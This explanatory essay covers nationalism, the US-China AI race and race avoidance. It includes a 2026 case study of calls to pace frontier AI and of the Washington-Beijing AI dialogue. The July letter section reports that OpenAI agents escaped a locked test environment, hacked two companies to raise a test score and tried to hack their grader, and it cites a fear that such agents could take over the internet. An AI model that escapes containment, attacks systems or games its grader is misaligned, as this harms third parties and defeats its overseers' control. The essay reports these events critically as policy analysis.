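# Nationalism and geopolitical rivalry as obstacles to shared values and cooperation on AI

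## What nationalism, an AI race and race avoidance mean

States as well as companies now compete over artificial intelligence (AI). Governments, above all those of the United States and China, treat the ability to build and use AI as a source of wealth and military strength, and politicians and executives often describe the competition as a race that one country will win. Many of them also say that a reckless race would be dangerous, because developers in a hurry skimp on safety. Nationalism is one common explanation for why their actions don't match their warnings. Judging that explanation requires clear definitions, because writers on AI use "nationalism", "race" and "cooperation" to mean several different things.

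### Nationalism, patriotism and rivalry

Philosophers mostly use "nationalism" to mean a set of beliefs, though in everyday speech it is often a term of abuse. The political philosopher David Miller, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nationalism* in 2025, finds three beliefs common to all its varieties. The first is that nations are real and valuable, so people who care about belonging to one are not mistaken. The second is that members of a nation owe one another duties that they do not owe to human beings in general. The third is that a nation has a claim to govern itself, though not necessarily through its own state. None of these beliefs requires a nation to be ahead of others, and a Scot can hold all three while thinking that Danes have the same claims for the same reasons.

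*Nation and nationalism* (Miller, 2017) distinguishes liberal nationalism, which upholds the right of individuals to form political communities with people they identify with, from authoritarian nationalism, which allows rulers to impose a national culture by force and may justify aggression against neighbouring peoples. Nationalists often also believe that their nation's standing against other nations is important in itself, apart from any safety or wealth it brings. This belief is not part of Miller's definition, but it matters most for AI. Someone who holds it can object to an agreement that makes both countries safer if the other country gains more.

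Patriotism is a character trait, a loyalty to one's country that includes pride in it and some preference for its needs. It is much older than nationalism. Greeks and Romans praised patriotism, whereas nations in the modern sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, depend on widespread literacy and on media that let millions of strangers picture themselves as one people. A patriot may accept foreign rulers if they govern well, but a nationalist cannot. Calling an attitude patriotism instead of nationalism does not make it safer, because both have versions that respect the equal claims of other countries and versions that do not.

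National interest is whatever makes a country safer or better off. A government can pursue it without any particular beliefs about nationhood, and doing so may well lead to cooperation. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues from national self-interest alone that no state should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Whether or not the argument is right, a defender of American interests could accept it without feeling any goodwill towards China.

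Geopolitical rivalry, finally, is competition between states for power and security, and it does not require nationalism. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that analysts since Thucydides have seen uneven growth, and the resulting shifts of power, as a cause of war. Thucydides wrote about Athens and Sparta, more than two thousand years before modern nations existed. Two states can fear each other simply because each step one takes for its own safety makes the other feel less safe, which scholars call the security dilemma. So competition between Washington and Beijing over AI does not by itself show that nationalism is at work. If this kind of fear explains most of their behaviour, less nationalist language would change little.

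### AI nationalism and sovereign AI

"AI nationalism" has a more technical meaning. Susan Aaronson, who studies digital trade at George Washington University, defined it in *The age of AI nationalism and its effects* (2024) as policy that hampers the production or trade of foreign AI, whether or not that is the direct intent. The clearest example is US export controls on chips. In 2022 the United States began to restrict exports of advanced semiconductors to China, Russia and some other countries, citing military and surveillance uses, and it has since broadened the rules. American officials deny that they want to hold back China's economy, while Chinese officials call the controls discriminatory. The controls fit Aaronson's definition whichever side is right, because they make it harder for Chinese firms to build AI.

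Defining AI nationalism by its effects covers many policies that have little to do with national feeling. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) includes European privacy law among possible trade distortions. That law lets personal data flow freely only to countries whose protections the EU judges adequate (fifteen as of 2024), but the EU wrote it to protect privacy. Aaronson also finds that most countries have adopted no AI nationalist policies. Those that have tend to be rich and already strong in AI, led by the United States, China and the European Union.

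Sovereign AI is a state's effort to have AI that it owns, runs or controls within its borders. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan research institute, defines AI sovereignty strictly, as a country developing the whole AI chain with its own data, workforce, infrastructure and factories. Few countries could do this. A looser definition from the legal scholar Luca Belli, whom Aaronson quotes, requires only the capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems. The EU was pursuing this looser kind of sovereignty when it opened its public supercomputers to European start-ups.

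Sovereign AI and AI nationalism overlap. A subsidy for local firms may put foreign ones at a disadvantage, and in the 2025 article Aaronson prefers to call sovereign-AI policies "AI nationalism" too, because they are oriented towards the nation. E-International Relations' *AI Nationalism and the Multipolar Future* uses the term even more broadly, for any use of AI that advances national interests, including writing national values into code. The narrower definition of 2024 is more useful for questions about cooperation, because it separates policies that take nothing from other countries, such as building a data centre for domestic hospitals, from those that give another country a grievance, such as cutting off its chips.

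### What the race is for

In July 2025 President Trump promised that America would win the AI race. He was speaking at an event titled "Winning the AI Race", according to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025). In September 2026 he said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" People disagree about what the winner would gain.

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, sees the race as military. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote his view that in military AI "speed wins". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, described the race in more commercial terms, saying that "the metric is market share" (Axios, *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, 2025). He meant the share of the world that uses American chips, models and applications, and he conceded that it would be hard to measure. For the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress,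 the goal was AGI, and in 2024 it recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire it. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five races. Four are to innovate, to put AI to work in the armed forces and intelligence agencies, to spread it through the economy, and to supply the world's AI infrastructure. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which they say both countries should avoid.

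The most consequential version is the race to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. Researchers reserve the word for this narrower and more alarming idea, but on 29 September 2026 the president made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI of any kind, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Those who urge a race to superintelligence in the researchers' sense usually assume that the first country to get there would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate every rival.

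That assumption matters because a race needs a finish line. Countries all try to grow richer, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that there is no "GDP race", since no level of income ends the contest. They accept a decisive strategic advantage as a finish line and see no other candidate. Arbel and Tokson doubt that AI has even that one, because discoveries leak. After OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model in September 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek took only four months to release its own. A lead would last only if the leader used it to conquer or permanently disable the other side, and it would be strange to call that winning a race. Their argument is weakest if AI systems begin to improve themselves, since a small lead might then compound into a decisive advantage. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power to prevent this.

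A race also requires competitors to share a goal. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes American companies as preoccupied with AGI, while most Chinese developers compete on efficiency, on adoption, and on putting AI into cars, phones and robots, though DeepSeek's founder is among the exceptions. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, concludes that competitors with different goals are not in a race with each other. If they are competing for customers, second place is still profitable, and they can live with common safety rules as rival airlines do. But second place in a contest for domination could mean subjection, and even a short delay looks too dangerous.

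The United States and China matter most in any version of the AI race. American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable models. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot build the closest competitors, most of which anyone can download. In spring 2026 Graylin estimated that Chinese models were two to three months behind, down from an earlier estimate of twelve to fourteen. Training and running such models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and the United States has the stronger position in supplying them. Most Chinese developers design their models for the American firm Nvidia's chips, and US export rules cover even some goods made abroad with American technology. Google, Microsoft and Amazon alone hold more than half of the world market for cloud infrastructure, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. Beijing also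 has some control. After Washington relaxed its limits on Nvidia's advanced H200 chip, the Chinese government restricted imports to favour domestic chipmakers. Other states are important too, notably the Netherlands, which exports machines for making advanced chips. But an agreement on the most powerful AI would bind too few of the leading developers if it left out either the United States or China.

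### Race avoidance

The idea that developers should avoid a race is older than the present rivalry over AI, and it first concerned teams of researchers. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams that each want to build the first powerful AI and can move faster by neglecting precautions. They found that at equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own conduct alone, more teams and more enmity between them could each make a disaster more likely. The teams in the model have no nationality, but nationalism could add to the enmity if it makes people mind a foreign victory more than a domestic one.

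Four years later, the idea became one of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which came out of a conference of AI researchers and others. The principle, called "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." It mentions teams but not nations. Two other principles come closer to world politics. One opposes an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, and the other reserves superintelligence for the benefit of humanity "rather than one state or organization". When Conn (2017) discussed the race-avoidance principle for the institute in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, the worry was mainly about companies that fear being crushed by a competitor, and China came up only in the closing questions.

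Race avoidance is also a modest principle, since it doesn't require anyone to stop, or even to slow down as a goal in itself. Pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities grow so that safety work can keep up, is more demanding, and a halt is more demanding still. Among states, race avoidance would mean governments cooperating so that neither they nor their companies cut corners to get ahead.

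Even this is difficult if the incentives are bad enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory, to set out the reasoning of those who favour racing. Two countries each get 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. (Only the order of the numbers matters.) Each country scores higher by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and end up with 2 instead of 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject these scores. They argue that a country that races alone also raises its own risk of catastrophe, so a score of 4 is too high.

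Graylin prefers to model part of the problem as a different game, the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each on their own, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Neither gains by deserting a partner who cooperates, but doubt about the partner can ruin the hunt. Graylin thinks commercial competition in AI resembles a stag hunt and military competition a prisoner's dilemma, with both games played over many rounds. This difference matters for nationalism because hostile language that breeds mistrust could wreck a stag hunt that would otherwise succeed, whereas even courteous language would not help in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

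### Values, interests and norms

People who call for cooperation on AI often say that it must rest on shared values, but sometimes they mean shared interests or shared norms. A shared value is a common belief about what is good. France and Canada, for example, both hold that voters should choose their government. A shared interest is an outcome that both sides want, possibly for different reasons. For example, neither the United States nor China wants AI that escapes human control. A shared norm is a rule that each side expects the other to follow, such as the rule that only humans may decide to launch nuclear weapons. Several states have given assurances that they will follow this rule, but Rendall and colleagues are not sure that every nuclear power would, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision.

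Two governments that disagree about free speech may fear the same accident, yet still fail to agree on a rule, or agree on one and suspect each other of breaking it. The Asilomar list contains both values and norms. One principle, that AI should be compatible with human dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity, is an ambitious statement of values. Race avoidance is only a norm for how developers behave towards one another, and a developer could comply with it while rejecting half of the other principle.

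In theory, avoiding a race requires an interest both sides already have and a rule each can trust the other to keep. If leaders say a race is bad, what stops them from agreeing to avoid one?

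## A test case: the call to slow AI down in autumn 2026 and how Washington and Beijing answered

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to help prepare a way of slowing AI down. In September the heads of several leading companies said that progress should slow. President Trump dismissed the idea the next day, and China's commerce ministry attacked it the day after. But before the month ended, the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks of AI. In this episode, people who agreed that a reckless race was dangerous still disagreed about who should give up what.

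### The July letter

The letter followed an accident. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents did this to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and until then a leading advocate of faster progress, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI paused its model training, and Altman later told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt to new capabilities.

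On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signers. By 2 August the statement had 1,324 signers (Willison, 2026), including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI; and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

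The signers were worried about AI speeding up AI research. Their reasoning, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, describes a prisoner's dilemma. They wrote that society may need to buy time, but that "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" needed for deliberate pacing.

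The signers cautiously asked for the means to slow AI down if necessary, not for an immediate slowdown, so even people content with the current pace could sign. They did not name a rival country or say what any country would have to concede. This vagueness probably helped the request win support across competing companies, but it left the hardest questions to whoever made the next proposal.

### Amodei's essay of 12 September

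Amodei made that proposal himself. In January he had described AI as an existential risk but thought it basically impossible to slow down, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, therefore presented Amodei's essay of 12 September as a change of course.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He feared that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the OpenAI accident, in which agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and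 tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. Milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, so he did not treat the accident as one competitor's failure.

He also explained why he had not supported earlier calls for a pause. In 2023, he argued, developers would have had little use for extra time because the models were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. Current models do show them, so an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend) could now greatly reduce the danger. Pacing, as he used the term, would still allow training and technical progress to continue.

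The plan had three steps, and each needed the consent of more people than the one before:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like that of an employee. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compared this to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, without waiting for anyone else.
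2. **Coordination among democracies.** Leading companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They would need government help, because competition law makes some agreements between rivals risky.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

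Amodei did not insist on this order, but the first step supports the others, because a company's promise to slow down means little if outsiders cannot see what the company is doing.

In the essay, Amodei also wanted the US government to block sales of powerful chips and chipmaking machines to China, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He also called for action against smugglers and against the remote use of foreign data centres from China. He described coordinated pacing as having the advantage that American developers could do it without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". Under his plan, China would eventually have to take part in the slowdown but would face tighter restrictions in the meantime.

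The other company heads responded quickly. Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, also agreed. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed the call too. A few days before the essay appeared, Pachocki had said that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed.

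These endorsements are good evidence of agreement on the aim but weaker evidence of agreement on the terms. Altman promised something a company can do alone, and favouring slower progress does not commit anyone to a view on chip sales. Not everyone in the United States supported the idea, and some critics, such as Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, did not trust the industry to police itself.

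### The replies of 13 and 14 September

Reporters asked Trump about the proposed slowdown on Sunday 13 September in Doonbeg, Ireland. He said that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". As Stanciuc pointed out, the companies whose leaders had called for the slowdown build most of the frontier models with which the United States is racing China.

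Trump also gave a reason unrelated to China. He told the reporters that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", and a few days earlier he had dismissed the fear of human extinction outright. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to slow down, even without foreign rivals. Because Trump gave both reasons in the same conversation, it is hard to tell whether he would have welcomed the proposal if China had been far behind. He did allow for some safety measures, saying "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that".

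China replied on Monday through the Global Times, a state-run newspaper. The commerce ministry saw the essay as more evidence that America sought "technological hegemony" in AI. Stan observed that the ministry was treating a chief executive's personal blog post as White House policy. This was an odd reading, since the president had just dismissed the essay's main proposal. The reading was more reasonable on chips, because Amodei was asking for stricter enforcement and wider use of a policy that Washington had followed since 2022, and a Chinese official could fairly take his words as support for it.

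The Global Times also collected the objections of three Chinese researchers, each of whom attacked the essay from a different side.

Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, called the proposal inappropriate, groundless and hostile. Xiang said Amodei accepted that pacing would eventually require China's cooperation, but wanted to restrict China's access to chips, computing power and models, openly aiming to widen the American lead. This describes the essay accurately. The two positions may not contradict each other, since a government can negotiate over safety with a country from which it withholds technology. But such an agreement would require China to slow down while in second place and to accept that its rival was working to keep it there. A Chinese leader might well refuse those terms even if they shared all of Amodei's fears about runaway agents.

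Xiao Qian, who works on AI governance at Tsinghua University, noted that China's open-source models are commercial rivals of Anthropic's own. Anthropic would face weaker competition if Chinese developers had fewer chips. This objection is commercial, and a rival company in California could also have made it. It does not show that Amodei is wrong or insincere, but it gives people in China a reason to discount what he says.

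Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other machines) at the Shenzhen Institute, was more interested in how Amodei and others describe the technology. He argued that once people say AI will determine national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary technology company. His argument helps explain the ministry's odd reading of the essay. If a company is part of a nation's strategic strength, foreigners will assume its chief executive speaks for that nation, regardless of his intentions or his president's opinion of him.

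Within two days, Amodei's essay drew opposite complaints. Trump suggested that slowing down would endanger the American lead, while China's commerce ministry suspected that the plan was a way to extend it. They could not both have been right about the plan's effect, although both were responding to what Amodei had written, Trump to the proposed slowdown and the ministry to the passages on chips.

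### The September talks and the Washington summit

The official talks had begun to take shape before Amodei's essay, so they were not a response to it. On 14 September, the day of the Chinese reply, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both governments to discuss pacing at an AI dialogue that it already expected that month. The angry replies to the essay did not prevent the dialogue.

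The AI talks took place on Sunday 20 September in New York, as part of trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. The official Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), summarises the economic talks and adds only that the teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues". The Chinese state radio report 总台环球资讯广播's *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026) described this as the first conversation about AI under the trade consultation mechanism. The officials negotiating tariffs and farm purchases were therefore also responsible for talks on the dangers of advanced AI.

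President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government published its own account of the results, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted the passages on AI from both. The full Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh of eight, after tariffs and drug enforcement and just before the loan of two pandas to Zoo Atlanta. The two versions agree in substance, but their wording differs:

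| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Their status | the two countries "established" the dialogue | the two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |

Most of these differences are small. Both versions contain the phrase "next exchange", which suggests that both governments counted the New York conversation as the first, whether or not the dialogue formally existed yet.

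The name is a bigger problem, because an agreement about dangerous AI needs both sides to know which systems it covers. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) also reported this as an agreement. None of the eight points on the Chinese list mentions it, and the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Four days after the visit, Trump made the new term official by executive order, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). He uses it broadly, for AI in general, and in that sense the two versions match. But a reader who takes the American text in the researchers' narrower sense would think that the incident channel excluded accidents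 like the one in July.

The two countries' promises were also limited. They would "exchange views" on risks and benefits and set up a channel for incidents. Neither passage defines an incident or requires either country to report one, and neither mentions slowing down, outside evaluators or limits on what developers may build. CBS News found no major breakthroughs at the summit, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

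The two governments put off negotiating over chips. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that Bessent secured only a two-month extension of the trade truce due to expire in November, which appeared to push technology restrictions into the next round of talks, along with tariffs and rare earth supplies. The delay made the agreement on AI easier to reach, because neither government had to settle the issue on which Beijing had attacked Amodei. Any more ambitious agreement would still have to address that issue.

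The two presidents described the danger differently. Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, whereas Xi said that the technology must develop under human control, as *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reported. Diao Daming, a scholar of international relations at Renmin University, told Chinese state radio that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to manage the pace and direction of AI and to keep it under human control. He was not announcing a policy, but the state broadcaster carried his view less than two weeks after the commerce ministry had denounced Amodei's plan. The idea of jointly managing AI's pace was evidently acceptable in China when it came without export controls and treated the two countries as equals.

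At home, Trump's position was also softer than his remarks at Doonbeg suggested. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the end of September on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Trump had rejected a slowdown, but he was willing to endorse some of the measures that would make it possible to verify one.

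### Shenzhen and the second essay

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The reported results were "minimum guardrails" for AI and a statement on humans in military decisions. Washington issued new chip rules around the same time.

Amodei published a second essay in the same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which mostly concerns American law. He proposed that Congress require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, as well as measures to pace the frontier more generally. Anthropic was already applying a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

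Amodei's position on China had changed very little. He praised the White House for arranging the incident hotline and encouraging further cooperation. But he now described his third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". In September he had summarized that step only in terms of authoritarian governments and verification, and had made his request about chips elsewhere in the essay. His definition of global coordination now included the combination that Xiang Ligang had objected to.

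Amodei also repeated his view that a pause or a halt was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A similar argument had led him to think in January that slowing down was impossible. He had since come to believe that developers could slow down, but not so much that an authoritarian state might overtake them. The restrictions on chips are meant to give developers room to slow down without being overtaken.

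Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote on 1 December that the proposals in Amodei's second essay had met with a chilly response outside Anthropic. Some of the opposition came from within the American industry and concerned China directly. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had disagreed with Amodei all year about China and open-source AI. Parekh noted that Huang was due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, after closed-door briefings with two House committees. The Democrats had won control of both houses in the midterm elections and would take over in January, so a new Congress would have to decide on most of what Amodei had proposed.

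### What the parties agreed and refused

By early December the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had agreed that AI development should slow down, and Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit outside evaluators. Six companies had accepted voluntary controls from the White House. The American and Chinese governments had agreed to discuss risks and benefits, open a channel for incidents and improve communication between their militaries. According to reports from Shenzhen, they had also agreed to the "minimum guardrails".

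The refusals came from three directions:

- **Trump refused the slowdown.** He put this partly in national terms, as a matter of staying ahead of China, and partly as a judgement that the dangers were unreal.
- **China's commerce ministry rejected Amodei's plan.** It did so entirely in national terms, as a case of American hegemony. The researchers quoted alongside it had more varied complaints, and Xiao Qian's was about business competition.
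- **Amodei refused to offer China chips, or to support a pause.** He spoke of democracies and authoritarian states more than of nations, but he also wanted to preserve the lead of the United States in particular.

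## The view that the race narrative is itself the obstacle

In September 2026, Trump and China's commerce ministry both responded to a safety proposal by talking about which country would lead. Some researchers think this habit is itself a large part of the problem. They argue that the race narrative, which treats AI as a contest that one nation will win, is inaccurate and also harmful, because a government that believes it is in a race will act as if it is. If they are right, people could remove part of the obstacle without settling any of the real disputes between the United States and China.

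### The argument from 2018 to 2026

This view depends on a distinction between race rhetoric and an actual race, which Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) drew in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They assessed the risks of both, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. Either can exist without the other. Laboratories may race without saying so, and a government may relax its safety rules to beat a country that is trying to do something else. A real race calls for an agreement between the competitors, whereas a mistaken belief in one calls for better information and another way of describing the technology, which they also tried to find. They did not think the race was imaginary, since companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China had just announced that it aimed for global leadership.

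Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes at length. He wrote that the story of America and China racing to dominate the world had started as "a fiction" and in important respects still was one. He accepted that the two countries compete, and he thought it plausible that AI might one day let the leader keep its lead indefinitely. But a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he found almost nobody outside the West promoting the stronger forms of the story.

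Ó hÉigeartaigh also thought the race narrative would make agreements harder to reach. Some officials would pursue superintelligence because they expected it to bring lasting power over every other nation. Others would regard that as fantasy but support many of the same policies to stay ahead in an important but ordinary technology. He asked whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if decision makers had held vastly different ideas of what the bomb could destroy.

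*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), which he wrote with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, turned to the people who spread the narrative and what they gained from it. Liu, a journalist, presented much of the material in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. She compares what technology companies said about China in newspaper advertisements, white papers, congressional hearings and comments to the government with the contracts, appointments and policies of the same years. She finds that companies invoked China to support export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation, three aims with little else in common. She acknowledges that some advocates believed what they said.

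### How the narrative spread

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence circles noticed at once, and the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored article in The Atlantic. That year, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman asked American intelligence officials for billions of dollars in public money, saying OpenAI had to keep up with a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the claim was only a sales pitch.

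In 2018, while answering senators' questions about Facebook's misuse of personal data, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, regards such warnings as typical. It says industry-motivated actors have been the main users of the arms-race idea since the mid-2010s and have used it chiefly to resist regulation.

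The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, gave the idea official weight in 2021. It warned that the United States was unprepared and recommended quintupling Pentagon spending on AI and tightening export controls on chipmaking equipment. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, was among the officials who prepared the chip controls of October 2022. The Defense Department's AI funding request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir and Scale AI, which had both urged more spending to counter China, won large contracts in this period.

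In 2024 opponents of a California bill, SB 1047, took up the same theme. The bill would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Both parties used this kind of language. Within days of DeepSeek releasing its reasoning model in January 2025, Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*).

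OpenAI's March 2025 comments on the Trump administration's AI plan are the clearest example of how useful the race narrative had become. Transformer counted more than thirty mentions of China and found that every policy proposal included one. OpenAI cited beating China as a reason to build data centres faster, have government agencies use more AI and relax copyright limits on training data. The count shows how OpenAI thought it could persuade officials, but not whether it succeeded. The theme was still current in September 2026. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, answered the call for a slowdown by saying that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

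### From race to deregulation

Johnson's two points often go together. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) calls the reasoning that joins them the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a nation must give up safety oversight to win. Abiri asks whether deregulation would deliver the security its supporters promise, while most critics argue about whether the race is real. He finds that the supporters rely on three assumptions.

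Advocates of deregulation assume that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri answers that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. They also assume that regulation holds innovation back. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and he points to research on environmental law, which has mostly found small effects on competitiveness. Their third assumption is that moving faster helps national security more than losing safeguards harms it. Abiri thinks the harm is greater at every stage, first because of cyberattacks and machine-made disinformation, later because models could help small groups make biological weapons, and in the long run because developers in a hurry would deploy AGI that nobody can control. If each great power deregulates for fear of the other, both are exposed to all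 these dangers.

The shrinking gap is Abiri's best evidence, because a lead of a few months is a poor reward for giving up safeguards. But a government whose rival is only a few months behind will also fear losing its lead if it slows down. His answer to the second assumption has a different weakness. Emission standards for cars are only loosely comparable to rules for AI, and pacing is *supposed* to slow development. His argument therefore supports audits and liability more than it supports slowing frontier development.

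### Racial imagery

Kerry McInerney (2024) argues in *Yellow Techno-Peril* that the idea of a US-China arms race in AI rests on racial feeling and is the newest version of the "Yellow Peril", an old Western image of Asian peoples as a threat to civilisation. While other critics had concentrated on how talk of an arms race affects diplomacy and safety, McInerney examines the history of Orientalism and racial fear that makes such talk sound natural to Western audiences.

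Talk of a technological race can arise without this history. Americans drew much the same lesson from the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957, though the Soviet Union was a mostly European power. But racial fear could make the race narrative harder to correct. People who fear a government's plans may relax when they read them, whereas people who fear a nation or a racial group have no such reason to change their minds. If McInerney is right, accurate information about China will do less good than Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's distinction suggests.

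### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Much of American policy depends on what people believe about China. Thompson (2026) writes in *How China Thinks About AI* that he often hears the argument that America must slow down before it builds something that escapes control, but can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. He has also met many people in the AI industry who say they are no experts on China and then defend American strategy on these grounds.

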